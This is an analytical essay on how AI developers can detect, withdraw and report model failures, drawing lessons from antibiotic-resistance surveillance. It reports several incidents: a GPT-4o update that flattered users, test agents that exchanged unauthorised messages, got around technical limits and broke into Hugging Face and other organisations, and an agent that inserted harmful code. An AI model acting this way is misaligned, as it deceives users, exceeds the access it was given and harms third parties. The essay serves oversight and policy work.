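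The delay occurred partly because few people looked for colistin resistance. Doctors seldom used the drug, and the European Union made monitoring for resistance compulsory only in 2014, and then only in *Salmonella* and *E. coli*. Testing is also difficult, because colistin's large molecules spread poorly through agar and stick to plastic laboratory equipment. Laboratories had not agreed on a method or on how to interpret the results. The gene was also most common outside hospitals. In the first report, 20.6% of 804 *E. coli* isolates from pigs at slaughter carried it, compared with 1.4% of 902 from patients.

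Once researchers knew the gene's sequence, they traced its history in archives within months. But a search for one gene can miss its relatives. In July 2016 researchers described mcr-2, a separate colistin resistance gene found in Belgian calves and piglets. Webb and colleagues expect that more such mechanisms remain undiscovered.

An archive also reflects what its collectors chose to keep. *Plasmid-mediated colistin resistance among human clinical Enterobacterales isolates* (Zelendova, Papagiannitsis and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of 682 colistin-resistant isolates that Czech programmes had collected for other purposes between 2009 and 2017. About 1% carried an mcr-family gene, the earliest from 2010. But only 14 of the 682 were *E. coli*, the species in which these genes turned out to be most common. When hospitals began collecting colistin-resistant isolates on purpose, the share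 with an mcr gene rose from 3% in 2018 to 9% in the first half of 2020.

Acting on the problem took much less time than recognizing it. China withdrew colistin as a growth promoter in animal feed in November 2016, a year after the first report, and the ban took full effect in April 2017. *Genomic Insights into the Colistin Resistant mcr-Carrying Escherichia coli Strains* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) tracked the gene in one hospital in Zhejiang province. It was present in 2.9% of *E. coli* isolates in 2016, 3.4% in 2017, 0.9% in 2018 and 0.7% in 2019. Only 13 isolates carried the gene. Chance alone would rarely produce such a drop, but data from one hospital cannot show that the ban caused it. Other Chinese studies also found that colistin resistance peaked between late 2016 and mid-2017, which makes the ban a likely explanation.

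AI developers can likewise recheck stored transcripts to find out which model version introduced a failure. This works only if the transcripts still exist, and privacy rules or users' settings often require their deletion. Developers could preserve some of the benefit by keeping a modest random sample for longer, from users who have agreed to this. A random sample also avoids the Czech archive's weakness, because its contents aren't chosen with an older problem in mind.

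### Alarm rules that accumulate evidence

The daily count of a known failure mode varies by chance, so somebody has to decide how large a rise deserves attention. Industrial engineers developed control charts for this purpose, which plot each day's count against a fixed limit. A count that reaches the limit triggers an alarm.

Suppose a developer normally confirms an average of four cases of a failure a day, and an update doubles the average to eight. If the chart triggers an alarm at 11 or more cases in a day, false alarms occur about once every 350 days, and the chart takes 5.4 days on average to detect the doubling. Lowering the limit to 9 cuts the average detection time to 2.5 days, but false alarms occur about every 47 days.

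A simple control chart ignores previous days, so a week of slightly high counts never triggers it. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds the excess from one day to the next:

*S*(today) = max(0, *S*(yesterday) + today's count − *k*).

The developer sets *k*, here 6, between the normal average and the average it wants to detect, and raises an alarm when *S* reaches a chosen threshold, here also 6. On ordinary days the count is usually below *k*, which pulls *S* back towards zero. Counts of 8, 7 and 9 on three successive days add 2, 1 and 3 to *S* and set off the alarm, although none reaches the control chart's limit of 11.

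With these settings CUSUM gives a false alarm about once in 370 days and detects the doubling in 3.6 days on average. That is about a third faster than the chart with the limit of 11, with roughly the same number of false alarms. A higher threshold would make false alarms rarer and detection slower. Both rules give more false alarms if cases come in clusters, for example from one business customer.

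False alarms also increase with the number of things monitored. A developer that tracks 200 failure modes, each producing one false alarm a year, has to investigate one about every two days. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, point to statistical methods that limit the share of alarms that are false across many monitors. They argue that hospitals should monitor medical AI with formal tests whose error rates are known, and should decide beforehand how large a decline in performance matters. Clinicians now often check average performance by hand from time to time, which can miss a decline in one group of patients and catch a general decline only after it has done harm. They cite a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance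 after release.

Dolin and colleagues consider models that make predictions, such as a patient's risk of a disease, and exclude language models. A hospital can eventually compare many of these predictions with what happened. A chatbot's developer usually has only a judge's opinion, so the accuracy of an alarm's stated error rate depends on how well people have measured the judge's errors.

### What a ten-day delay costs

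The normal count for a new failure mode is zero, so a few confirmed cases are enough for an alarm. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, and a faulty update makes the model fail in one of every 10,000, or 1,000 a day. The developer checks 5,000 randomly chosen transcripts daily with a judge that catches 80% of failures, so it finds 5,000 × 1/10,000 × 0.8 = 0.4 cases a day. If three cases trigger an alarm, the alarm comes after 3/0.4 = 7.5 days on average. Confirming the failure and withdrawing the update takes three more days, so the model fails about 10,500 times over 10.5 days.

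The table changes one part of the example at a time.

| Change | Days until alarm | Days until withdrawal | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 10.5 | 10,500 |
| Confirm and withdraw in one day | 7.5 | 8.5 | 8,500 |
| Judge 10,000 transcripts a day | 3.75 | 6.75 | 6,750 |
| Raise the alarm at the first case | 2.5 | 5.5 | 5,500 |
| Release to 1% of users and take all 5,000 transcripts from them | 7.5 | 10.5 | 105 |

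The last row describes a staged release, in which a developer gives an update to a small group before everyone else. Only 100,000 conversations a day use the faulty version, so it fails ten times a day instead of 1,000. The delay is no shorter, because the developer reads the same number of transcripts and the failure is equally common in them.

The example assumes that the failure rate stays constant, that cases are unrelated, that the judge reads each transcript on the same day, and that the 1% use the model much as everyone else does. The delay would also vary around its average, and one time in ten the third case would take more than 13 days to appear.

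The example also assumes no false positives. A judge with 99.9% specificity would wrongly flag about five of the 5,000 transcripts every day, and an extra 0.4 flags a day would be hard to detect among them, even with CUSUM. But a person can check five flagged transcripts in less than half an hour, so the alarm can count only confirmed cases.

A staged release also protects the other users only if the developer waits long enough before extending it. After two days, the chance of having found three cases is only about 5%. Raising it to 95% would take about 16 days, which is a long time to hold back an update that is probably harmless. Judging 50,000 of the group's 100,000 daily conversations would shorten the wait to less than two days. It therefore makes sense to read far more transcripts than usual during the first days of a release, when each one represents fewer users.

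### How long it took in practice

Three sets of events from 2025 and 2026 have well-documented dates. In the first, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, flatter its users. In the other two, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems. The break-ins happened during security tests with some safeguards deliberately switched off, not in public use. They still help in studying delay because both companies had records of the misbehaviour long before they understood it.

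| | GPT-4o update (2025) | OpenAI's tests (2026) | Anthropic's tests (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First known occurrence | 24 April | 12 May (unauthorised messages), 11 July (break-in at Hugging Face) | January |
| First warning | Before release, from expert testers | Late May, from an internal team | None before the search in July |
| Recognition by the developer | By 27 April | 20 July | 24 July (three incidents), August (a fourth) |
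| Notice to others | 27 April | 20 July | 27 July, for the first three |
| Action | Withdrawal on 28 and 29 April | Shutdown of the models by 25 July | Halt to the tests on 23 July |

#### The flattering update

OpenAI released the GPT-4o update to all ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version praised poor ideas, encouraged impulsive decisions and reinforced users' anger and doubts. Users complained publicly, and by Sunday 27 April OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night as a stopgap and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days.

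This was quick because the flattery appeared in ordinary conversations, where anyone could see it. Public complaints would be much less reliable for detecting a failure that occurred once in 10,000 conversations or that users could not recognise.

OpenAI could have acted even earlier. According to its review, published on 2 May 2025, some expert testers felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company gave more weight to good test results and to a trial in which a small share of users seemed to like the new version. None of its release tests measured flattery. The trial was a form of staged release, but it relied largely on users' approval, which flattery tends to increase. The review reported no search of older conversations for the same behaviour.

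#### OpenAI's test agents

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a timeline of the first break-in. A research model that OpenAI did not intend to release was mainly responsible, although agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, also took part. During training in May, agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving messages for one another on an internal service. By 26 May some had reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access at about that time, but the managers responsible for security incidents did not learn how significant the messages were.

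Staff then had two more chances to intervene. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to agents in a security test. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the overloaded service had failed, responders found that agents had taken control of it. The responders rebuilt the service, and testing resumed on 7 July. Agents regained internet access the next day and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, on 11 July.

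Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company detected it earlier that week, when a language model sorting its security alerts helped to connect several of them. Hugging Face did not know whose model was responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI said it was one of its own, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported.

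OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's systems led to an investigation. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords or access keys among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI recognised its part in the attack nine days after the first break-in and 55 days after the first known internet access.

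Most of this delay came after people had seen warning signs, so a larger sample would not have removed it. Better monitoring might still have helped. OpenAI's AI monitors for its internal coding agents did not cover these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. It made this estimate with hindsight, and it had also used lessons from the incident to make the monitors in its later reviews catch more behaviour of this kind.

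Searches of old records showed that the problem began before the break-in and extended beyond it. OpenAI's reviewers found that serious unauthorised communication and attempts to get around technical limits had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. They also found that no OpenAI model had ever correctly answered 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Taking extra samples from sessions on apparently impossible tasks would therefore have been useful.

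#### Anthropic's test agents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records of 141,006 test runs. The search began on 23 July and by the next day had revealed three incidents in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

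The earliest of these incidents dated from April and went unrecognised for about three months, although the search took only a day. Like the bacteria from the 1980s chickens, the evidence was already in storage, but nobody had looked for it. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July, and the two it managed to reach had not noticed anything. Hugging Face, which used AI to sort its alerts, may therefore have been an unusually well-prepared victim. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, also suggests this and points out that none of the tests had real-time monitoring.

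In September, Anthropic reported that its first search had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff came across them in August while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator, and found a fourth incident, which dated from January and had gone undetected for at least six months.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This is reassuring, though the search can miss cases for the same reasons as any judge. Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. They missed one of the known incidents because the model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true.

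Speed also made the first explanation less accurate. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. In September, after rerunning parts of the sessions with altered evidence, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased and that they had acted recklessly. Publishing early was still sensible, because the affected organisations could start repairs while the investigation continued. Confirming an incident takes much less time than explaining it, so developers can warn those affected before they have an explanation.

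People outside the AI companies sometimes notice problems first. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. During the institute's own tests, an agent tried to insert harmful code into a public software project. According to IST, the project's maintainer recognised the attempt and rejected the code.

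### Withdrawing a model

OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update because the previous version was still available and worked well. A developer that wants this option has to keep the old version ready to run and check that restoring it will not bring back a failure that the update fixed. Smaller measures, such as changing the standing instructions or turning off one tool, are often quicker but may only partly solve the problem.

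Even a model without customers can be hard to remove. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work using the family of research models behind the break-in and had locked away their weights. Two days later it stopped training and running the main model and others derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down another version in the family. A complete list of where each version runs and which models were derived from it would make withdrawal faster.

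The developer also has to decide whether to act before confirmation. In the worked example, 3,000 of the 10,500 failures occur in the three days after the alarm. Suspending the update as soon as the alarm sounds would prevent these failures, but false alarms would then interrupt the service. Suspension is worthwhile when the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the chance that the alarm is real, exceeds the harm caused by the interruption.

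OpenAI has adopted a rule of this kind for its internal research. For the most severe alerts, the monitoring system contacts staff at any hour, and they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June the default had been to let the test continue. Hugging Face made a similar change after the attack, which had run over a weekend, and now aims to reach a responder within minutes on any day.

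Confirmation can also be faster. Hugging Face used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. It lost some time because the commercial models it tried first refused to process the attackers' commands, so it had to switch to a model with published weights that it ran on its own computers. Investigators of AI failures may often need to give a model harmful material, so they should check in advance that the model will process it.

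A 30-minute rule would be harder to apply to a public service, where a mistaken suspension could disrupt the work of millions of people. Staged release makes the rule more practical. If only 1% of users have the new version, returning them to the old one causes little disruption, so the developer can act on weaker evidence.

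## Getting failures reported

A developer that confirms a failure has to decide whether to tell anyone outside the company. Disclosure mostly benefits others. When OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records and found three similar incidents. OpenAI gained little from the disclosure, and it soon faced official inquiries and later a lawsuit.

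Organisations that look hardest for failures appear worst because they find more of them. Suppose two developers' models both fail once in 10,000 conversations. One developer checks a million transcripts and reports 100 failures, while the other checks 10,000 and reports one. Someone comparing only the failure counts would think the more careful developer's model was a hundred times worse. Publishing the number of transcripts checked would correct this impression, but a developer can also protect its reputation by checking less.

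Health services have the same problem. According to *The New Precision Stewards?*, reports of resistant infections can reveal mismanagement or a weak health system, and leaders around the world have withheld health data because they feared political trouble or damage to the local economy.

### The dispute over the name NDM-1

NDM, the enzyme whose arrival Greek hospitals overlooked, is short for New Delhi metallo-β-lactamase. *Science, Names Giving and Names Calling* (Singh, 2011) traces the name to a 59-year-old man of Indian origin who lived in Sweden. He fell ill while visiting India in 2007 and was treated there, including at a hospital in New Delhi. A urine sample taken in Sweden in January 2008 contained *Klebsiella pneumoniae* with an unknown enzyme that destroys carbapenems. The researchers who described the enzyme in 2009 named it after the city.

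The trouble began in August 2010, when a second paper, *Emergence of a new antibiotic resistance mechanism*, reported 143 isolates with NDM-1 from India and Pakistan and 37 from the United Kingdom. Indian politicians and doctors saw the name as an attack on the country's growing business of treating foreign patients. The paper's first author, who worked in Chennai, publicly rejected a closing passage that he said advised people against elective surgery in India. He said a colleague in Cardiff had edited the report, although the paper states that all its authors approved the final version.

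*A comparative analysis of how the media in the United Kingdom and India...* (Saliba, Washer and colleagues, 2016) examined 54 British and 187 Indian newspaper articles about NDM-1. In India, the argument over naming it after New Delhi dominated the coverage, and officials tried to discredit the research. The editor of *The Lancet* apologised for the name in January 2011 but stood by the science (NDTV, *Shouldn't have named Superbug 'New Delhi'*, 2011).

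In April 2011 a team from Cardiff reported the gene in 2 of 50 samples of Delhi's drinking water and 51 of 171 samples of seepage water. A British television crew had collected the samples and sent them to the United Kingdom by courier. According to Padma, writing for the news site SciDev.Net, India's health ministry said the finding was not significant, and the head of the Indian Council of Medical Research called the export of the samples illegal. A microbiologist in New Delhi considered the research sound but its conduct unethical. He added that Indian scientists who plan a foreign collaboration properly find it extremely hard to get permission.

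The dispute also damaged surveillance. According to The Hindu's *Chennai Declaration holds key for antibiotic resistance*, discussion of resistance stalled in India, and Indian researchers could no longer share isolates or data with foreign groups. Discussion resumed in August 2012, when Indian medical societies met in Chennai and called for a national policy, including a ban on selling antibiotics without a prescription.

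In 2015 WHO advised against naming new human diseases after places. The enzyme NDM-1 had already been named after New Delhi, and the advice covered only diseases. Singh had proposed a name based on the enzyme's properties, but Chakraborty (2026), in *New Delhi metallo-β-lactamase 1*, notes that nobody formally addressed the objections to the name NDM-1 and that scientists everywhere now use it. By the end of 2025 they had numbered the variants up to NDM-63.

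AI researchers can avoid this harm by naming a failure mode after the behaviour, as OpenAI did with "calculator hacking", rather than after the company whose model first showed it. But the name was only part of the problem, because India was blamed for an enzyme that a Swedish laboratory had found. A country or company that expects to be blamed for what outsiders find has a reason to withhold samples or transcripts from them.

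### Duty, payment and help

Health authorities have tried to change these incentives by requiring reports, paying for them, or offering something useful in return.

Since 2001, England has legally required hospitals to report every bloodstream infection caused by methicillin-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus* (MRSA), a bacterium that causes dangerous infections in hospitals. In 2004 the government told hospitals to halve these infections, which many experts thought impossible, but the number fell by about 80% (Duerden, Fry and Johnson, 2015, *The Control of Methicillin-Resistant Staphylococcus aureus Blood Stream infections in England*).

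It is hard to say how much of the fall came from reporting, because hospitals also began screening patients for MRSA, took more care with catheters and improved their use of antibiotics. *Prospective genomic surveillance of methicillin-resistant Staphylococcus aureus (MRSA) associated with bloodstream infection* says that surveillance and infection control likely played a major role, but that changes in the bacteria may also have contributed. The reports did at least let the government set a target and check whether hospitals met it.

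A comparison between countries supports the same conclusion. In *Policy implementation for methicillin-resistant Staphylococcus aureus in seven European countries*, Kinoshita, Tokumasu and colleagues (2017) tracked the share of *S. aureus* isolates that were MRSA. They measured the change from the year surveillance became mandatory or, in countries where it was not mandatory, from the year with the highest share. They left the Netherlands out of this comparison because surveillance became mandatory there before the study period.

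| Country | Mandatory surveillance since | MRSA share at the start | MRSA share in 2015 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2001 | 45.4% | 10.8% | 76% |
| France | 2001 | 33.4% | 15.7% | 53% |
| Belgium | 2006 | 22.0% | 12.3% | 44% |
| Germany | 2009 | 18.5% | 11.2% | 39% |
| Italy | None | 44.0% | 34.1% | 23% |
| Spain | None | 28.0% | 25.3% | 10% |

Starting from the worst year tends to exaggerate the fall in Italy and Spain, so the true difference may be larger than in the table. But the countries with mandatory surveillance had also adopted more of the other measures against MRSA, and Kinoshita and colleagues say they cannot show causation.

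The evidence that a duty makes reports more complete is clearer. The UK Health Security Agency's *Annual epidemiological commentary* (2026) also covers bloodstream infections with *E. coli*. In the financial year 2019 to 2020, 5,153 reports lacked information on whether the patient had previously been in the care of the same hospital trust. The agency made this information mandatory in late 2019, and in later years no more than two reports a year lacked it. Hospitals can still choose whether to state the likely source of the infection, and the share that do so fell from 85.5% in 2012 to 2013 to 49.7% in 2024 to 2025.

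England's rate of MRSA bloodstream infections rose by 17.4% in the year to March 2025, the largest annual increase since surveillance began. Requiring every hospital to report infections does not keep them down by itself, but it lets the agency be fairly confident that the rise is real.

The United States has used payment to encourage reporting. Robillard and colleagues describe a rule that took effect in 2024, under which hospitals in a programme run by Medicare, the public health insurer for older people, must submit data on resistance and antibiotic use to CDC. Hospitals that fail to meet the programme's requirements receive lower Medicare payments. They wrote in the rule's first months, too early to measure its effect, but expected hospitals unfamiliar with CDC's system to struggle. They also stressed that the data would improve care only if hospitals used them. Because the payment depends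 on submitting data, it gives hospitals no direct reason to test more patients.

Help with laboratory work gives hospitals a reason to report other than the threat of punishment. When an American hospital laboratory finds an unusual pattern of resistance, it can send the isolate to CDC's network of public laboratories, which covers all 50 states. The network runs further tests and returns the results, which help the hospital treat its patient. Laboratories in 130 countries use WHONET, free software from WHO that helps them manage their results and converts the results into a standard form.

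In Wisconsin, 138 laboratories belong to a network that offers training and regular contact with public health staff. When the network pooled results from 72 laboratories in 2014, it found weaknesses in local testing, so it had one central laboratory retest important isolates from every region. These examples show that laboratories will join such schemes, but they don't show that resistance falls as a result.

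All three methods could work for AI. Governments could buy AI services only from companies that report failures. White House memoranda in 2024 required this of federal contractors, but a new administration replaced the memoranda. A public laboratory could offer small companies and hospitals a well-tested AI judge and investigate odd transcripts they sent in. Large developers need less of this help and might prefer information about their competitors' failures, so a shared system could give full access only to companies that contribute.

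### What the law requires of AI developers

Europe and the United States have mainly chosen to require reporting by law. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) call the existing rules narrow and fragmented. The table lists the main rules as of December 2026, with deadlines taken directly from the laws and the EU code.

| Rule | Who must report what | To whom | How fast | Must anyone publish the reports? | In force? |
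|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems: deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental rights, serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure | No | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models: serious incidents | The EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | No | Yes |
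| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Companies that signed the code: serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | The EU's AI Office | 2 days for infrastructure; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | No | Yes, for those that signed |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models: catastrophic harm, some security breaches and losses of control, some deception of the developer by a model | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No, but the office is to publish anonymous yearly summaries from 2027 | Yes |
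| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers: similar incidents | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No | From January 2027 |

The first row changed in July 2026, when an amendment to the AI Act postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Until December 2027, the EU's reporting duty in practice applies only to the makers of the most powerful models.

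These laws would miss most new failure modes because they apply only when the harm or danger is grave. Calculator hacking, which misled many users slightly, would not have been reportable under any of them. SB 53 does not clearly cover the break-in at Hugging Face either, because its rule on losses of control requires death or injury, and nobody was hurt. Of all the rules in these laws, SB 53's rule on deception comes closest to covering misalignment itself. It applies when a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only outside tests designed to provoke this and only if the behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

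Companies also tend to report only what a definition requires. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), which reviews reporting in nine safety-critical American industries, cites research on laws that require companies to report stolen data to state attorneys general. These laws reduced complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, so a duty to report can change behaviour. However, some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report thefts even when the thief had also taken the key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

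Another weakness of the deadlines is that they start only once the company knows about the incident. The earliest of the three break-ins that Anthropic found in July 2026 had happened in April, so even a two-day deadline would have started about three months after the break-in. A company that never searches its records has nothing to report, so the duty to report needs to come with a minimum level of surveillance, such as a random sample of a stated size. The AI Act and the code require some providers to monitor their products after release, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither specifies how to analyse the data.

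Other developers may not learn anything from the reports either. In the EU, reports on high-risk systems and on general-purpose models go to different authorities, and no authority has to combine or publish them. China also has a reporting duty for generative AI, but Wei and Heim describe it as covering illegal content, which is different from new kinds of misbehaviour.

Whether a company obeys depends largely on its chances of being found out. Let *C* be the cost of reporting a failure, from lawsuits and lost customers, and *q* the chance that somebody else exposes a failure the company has hidden. Exposure would bring the same cost *C*, a fine *F* and a further loss *L* because the company had hidden the failure. A company that cares only about money reports if

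*C* < *q*(*C* + *F* + *L*).

If reporting a failure would cost a company $20 million, being exposed after staying silent might bring the same cost, plus a fine and further losses. SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation. With a 10% chance of exposure, the company saves money on average by staying silent unless the further losses exceed $179 million. With a 50% chance, that threshold drops to $19 million. Raising the fine to $10 million would lower each threshold by only $9 million. Employees, users and outside researchers who can safely reveal a failure therefore do more to enforce the duty to report than a moderately higher fine would.

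### Voluntary commitments

Companies have also made promises that go beyond the law. On 29 September 2026, several signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. An auditor could discover failures that a company has kept quiet about, but neither deadline requires anyone to report an incident.

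Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. The agreement sets no deadlines, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. An alert about a new failure mode might therefore never reach two of the largest developers.

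In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Google and Meta, announced that its members had agreed to share information with each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities of frontier models. Reporting a problem this way does a company less harm than reporting it publicly, because competitors learn of it but customers and the press do not. Because the reports are private, outsiders cannot tell how much the members share. A company could also benefit from the others' reports while contributing few itself.

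### The lawsuit against OpenAI

The events after the July break-in, which OpenAI has called a "warning shot", show what a company can expect when its failures become public. By early August, according to IST, campaign groups had asked the White House and Congress for a federal investigation, a congressional subcommittee had requested a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve its records. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

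The complaint concerns OpenAI's safeguards, not its decision to disclose, but other companies may still learn to disclose less. OpenAI published a detailed timeline, including its on-call staff's advice to let the test continue. Other developers need this detail to avoid the same mistake, but it is also useful to anyone trying to prove negligence, so a cautious lawyer might advise the next company to publish only a paragraph.

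However, silence might not have protected OpenAI. Hugging Face had detected and announced the intrusion before OpenAI recognised its own part in it, and investigators might eventually have identified the models, so *q* in the formula above was high. Anthropic's disclosure is a better test of whether companies report incidents when they could stay silent, because the two victims it managed to reach had noticed nothing. But this was one company's choice under intense public attention, so it is weak evidence of what other companies would do with less attention on them.

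Courts and regulators could preserve the incentive by reducing penalties for failures that a company promptly reports itself and increasing them for failures it hides. The company would still have to compensate its victims. To qualify for the lower penalty, it would have to give a full account, and a standard form would make it easier to judge whether the account was complete. IST found that the disclosures of that summer varied in detail and asked what a standard form should contain. It considered the UK AI Security Institute's report the most thorough. The institute may have found it easier to be candid because, as a government body, it has no customers to lose, although it was describing misbehaviour during its own tests.

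### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees have more to lose than companies. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information.

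The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

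It is not clear from these statements who is right. A company has good reasons to restrict some information, such as users' conversations or unrepaired security holes, but it could cite the same policies to silence critics. Either way, the effect on colleagues depends on what they believe happened. Wei and Heim cite research showing that fear of exposure and reprisal is a main reason people do not report incidents, and that this fear persists even when reports are anonymous.

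California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against employees who report certain concerns, if their job includes responsibility for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. The employees must reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

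An outside evaluator such as METR is not on that list. The protection also does not cover reports of lesser failures, such as a chatbot faking its searches. Lawmakers could add approved evaluators to the list. Developers and evaluators could also agree in writing, before an evaluation starts, on what staff may share and who decides in doubtful cases. Employees would then know what they were allowed to share, and it would be easier to judge afterwards whether someone had broken the rules.

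### Confidential reports and the objection to them

Advocates of protected reporting often cite the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send reports of errors and near misses to the space agency NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), generally cannot use the reports to punish anyone. According to Wei and Heim, the system has received more than two million reports since 1975 and has revealed hazards that no other source did.

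Much of the value of reporting comes from near misses. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Similarly, an agent that tries to delete a customer's files but lacks permission does no damage. No law in the table requires a report of the attempt, but it reveals the same failure mode as a successful deletion.

The aviation system has not been easy to copy. American railways set up a similar scheme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be more willing, because these companies compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details. Some of the FAA's other voluntary schemes depend on trade unions, which barely exist in the AI industry. And because people use the same model in medicine,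 finance and education, no single regulator oversees AI as the FAA oversees aviation.

The main objection to confidential reporting is that it can shield companies from accountability. Suppose a developer learns that its chatbot encourages users to stop taking their medicine. If filing a confidential report gave the developer immunity, it could file one, leave the chatbot unchanged and tell users nothing. Close cooperation with an industry can also lead to regulatory capture, in which the regulator begins to serve the companies it is supposed to control.

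Careful rules can prevent the worst of this. The aviation system does not protect people from the consequences of accidents or crimes. It mainly protects the individuals who file reports, and does not release an airline from its duties. A similar reporting system for AI would protect the engineer who reports a failure while leaving the company liable for the harm. Investigators could not use the report itself as evidence, but they could still examine the company's logs. Because this would give companies less incentive to report their own failures, they also need a legal duty to do so.

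Wei and Heim observe that few reporting systems pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals call for opposite designs. They suggest that achieving both could require separate systems. CSET's *Explainer for “An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting”*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises a proposal of March 2024 to combine mandatory, voluntary and public reports. It warns that voluntary reporting in American health care has missed incidents and produced data that analysts cannot compare. For AI misalignment, the work could be divided like this:

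| Route | Who reports | What they report | Who receives it | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | Developers and large deployers | Serious harm, and failure modes above an agreed rate | A regulator | None for the company, but lower penalties for prompt reports |
| Voluntary | Employees, evaluators and researchers | Near misses and unexplained behaviour | A body with no power to punish | Confidentiality and protection from retaliation |
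| Public | Users, families and journalists | Anything that seems wrong | One public contact point | Optional anonymity |

Public reporting has to start where people already complain. In a European survey that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had reported a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a public authority. Most complaints about a chatbot will therefore reach the company that offers it, which may not have built the model. The rules could require that company to pass on serious complaints. Users who prefer to report to the government need only one address if its staff forward each report to the right agency, as the US Coast Guard's National Response Center does for oil spills and railway accidents.

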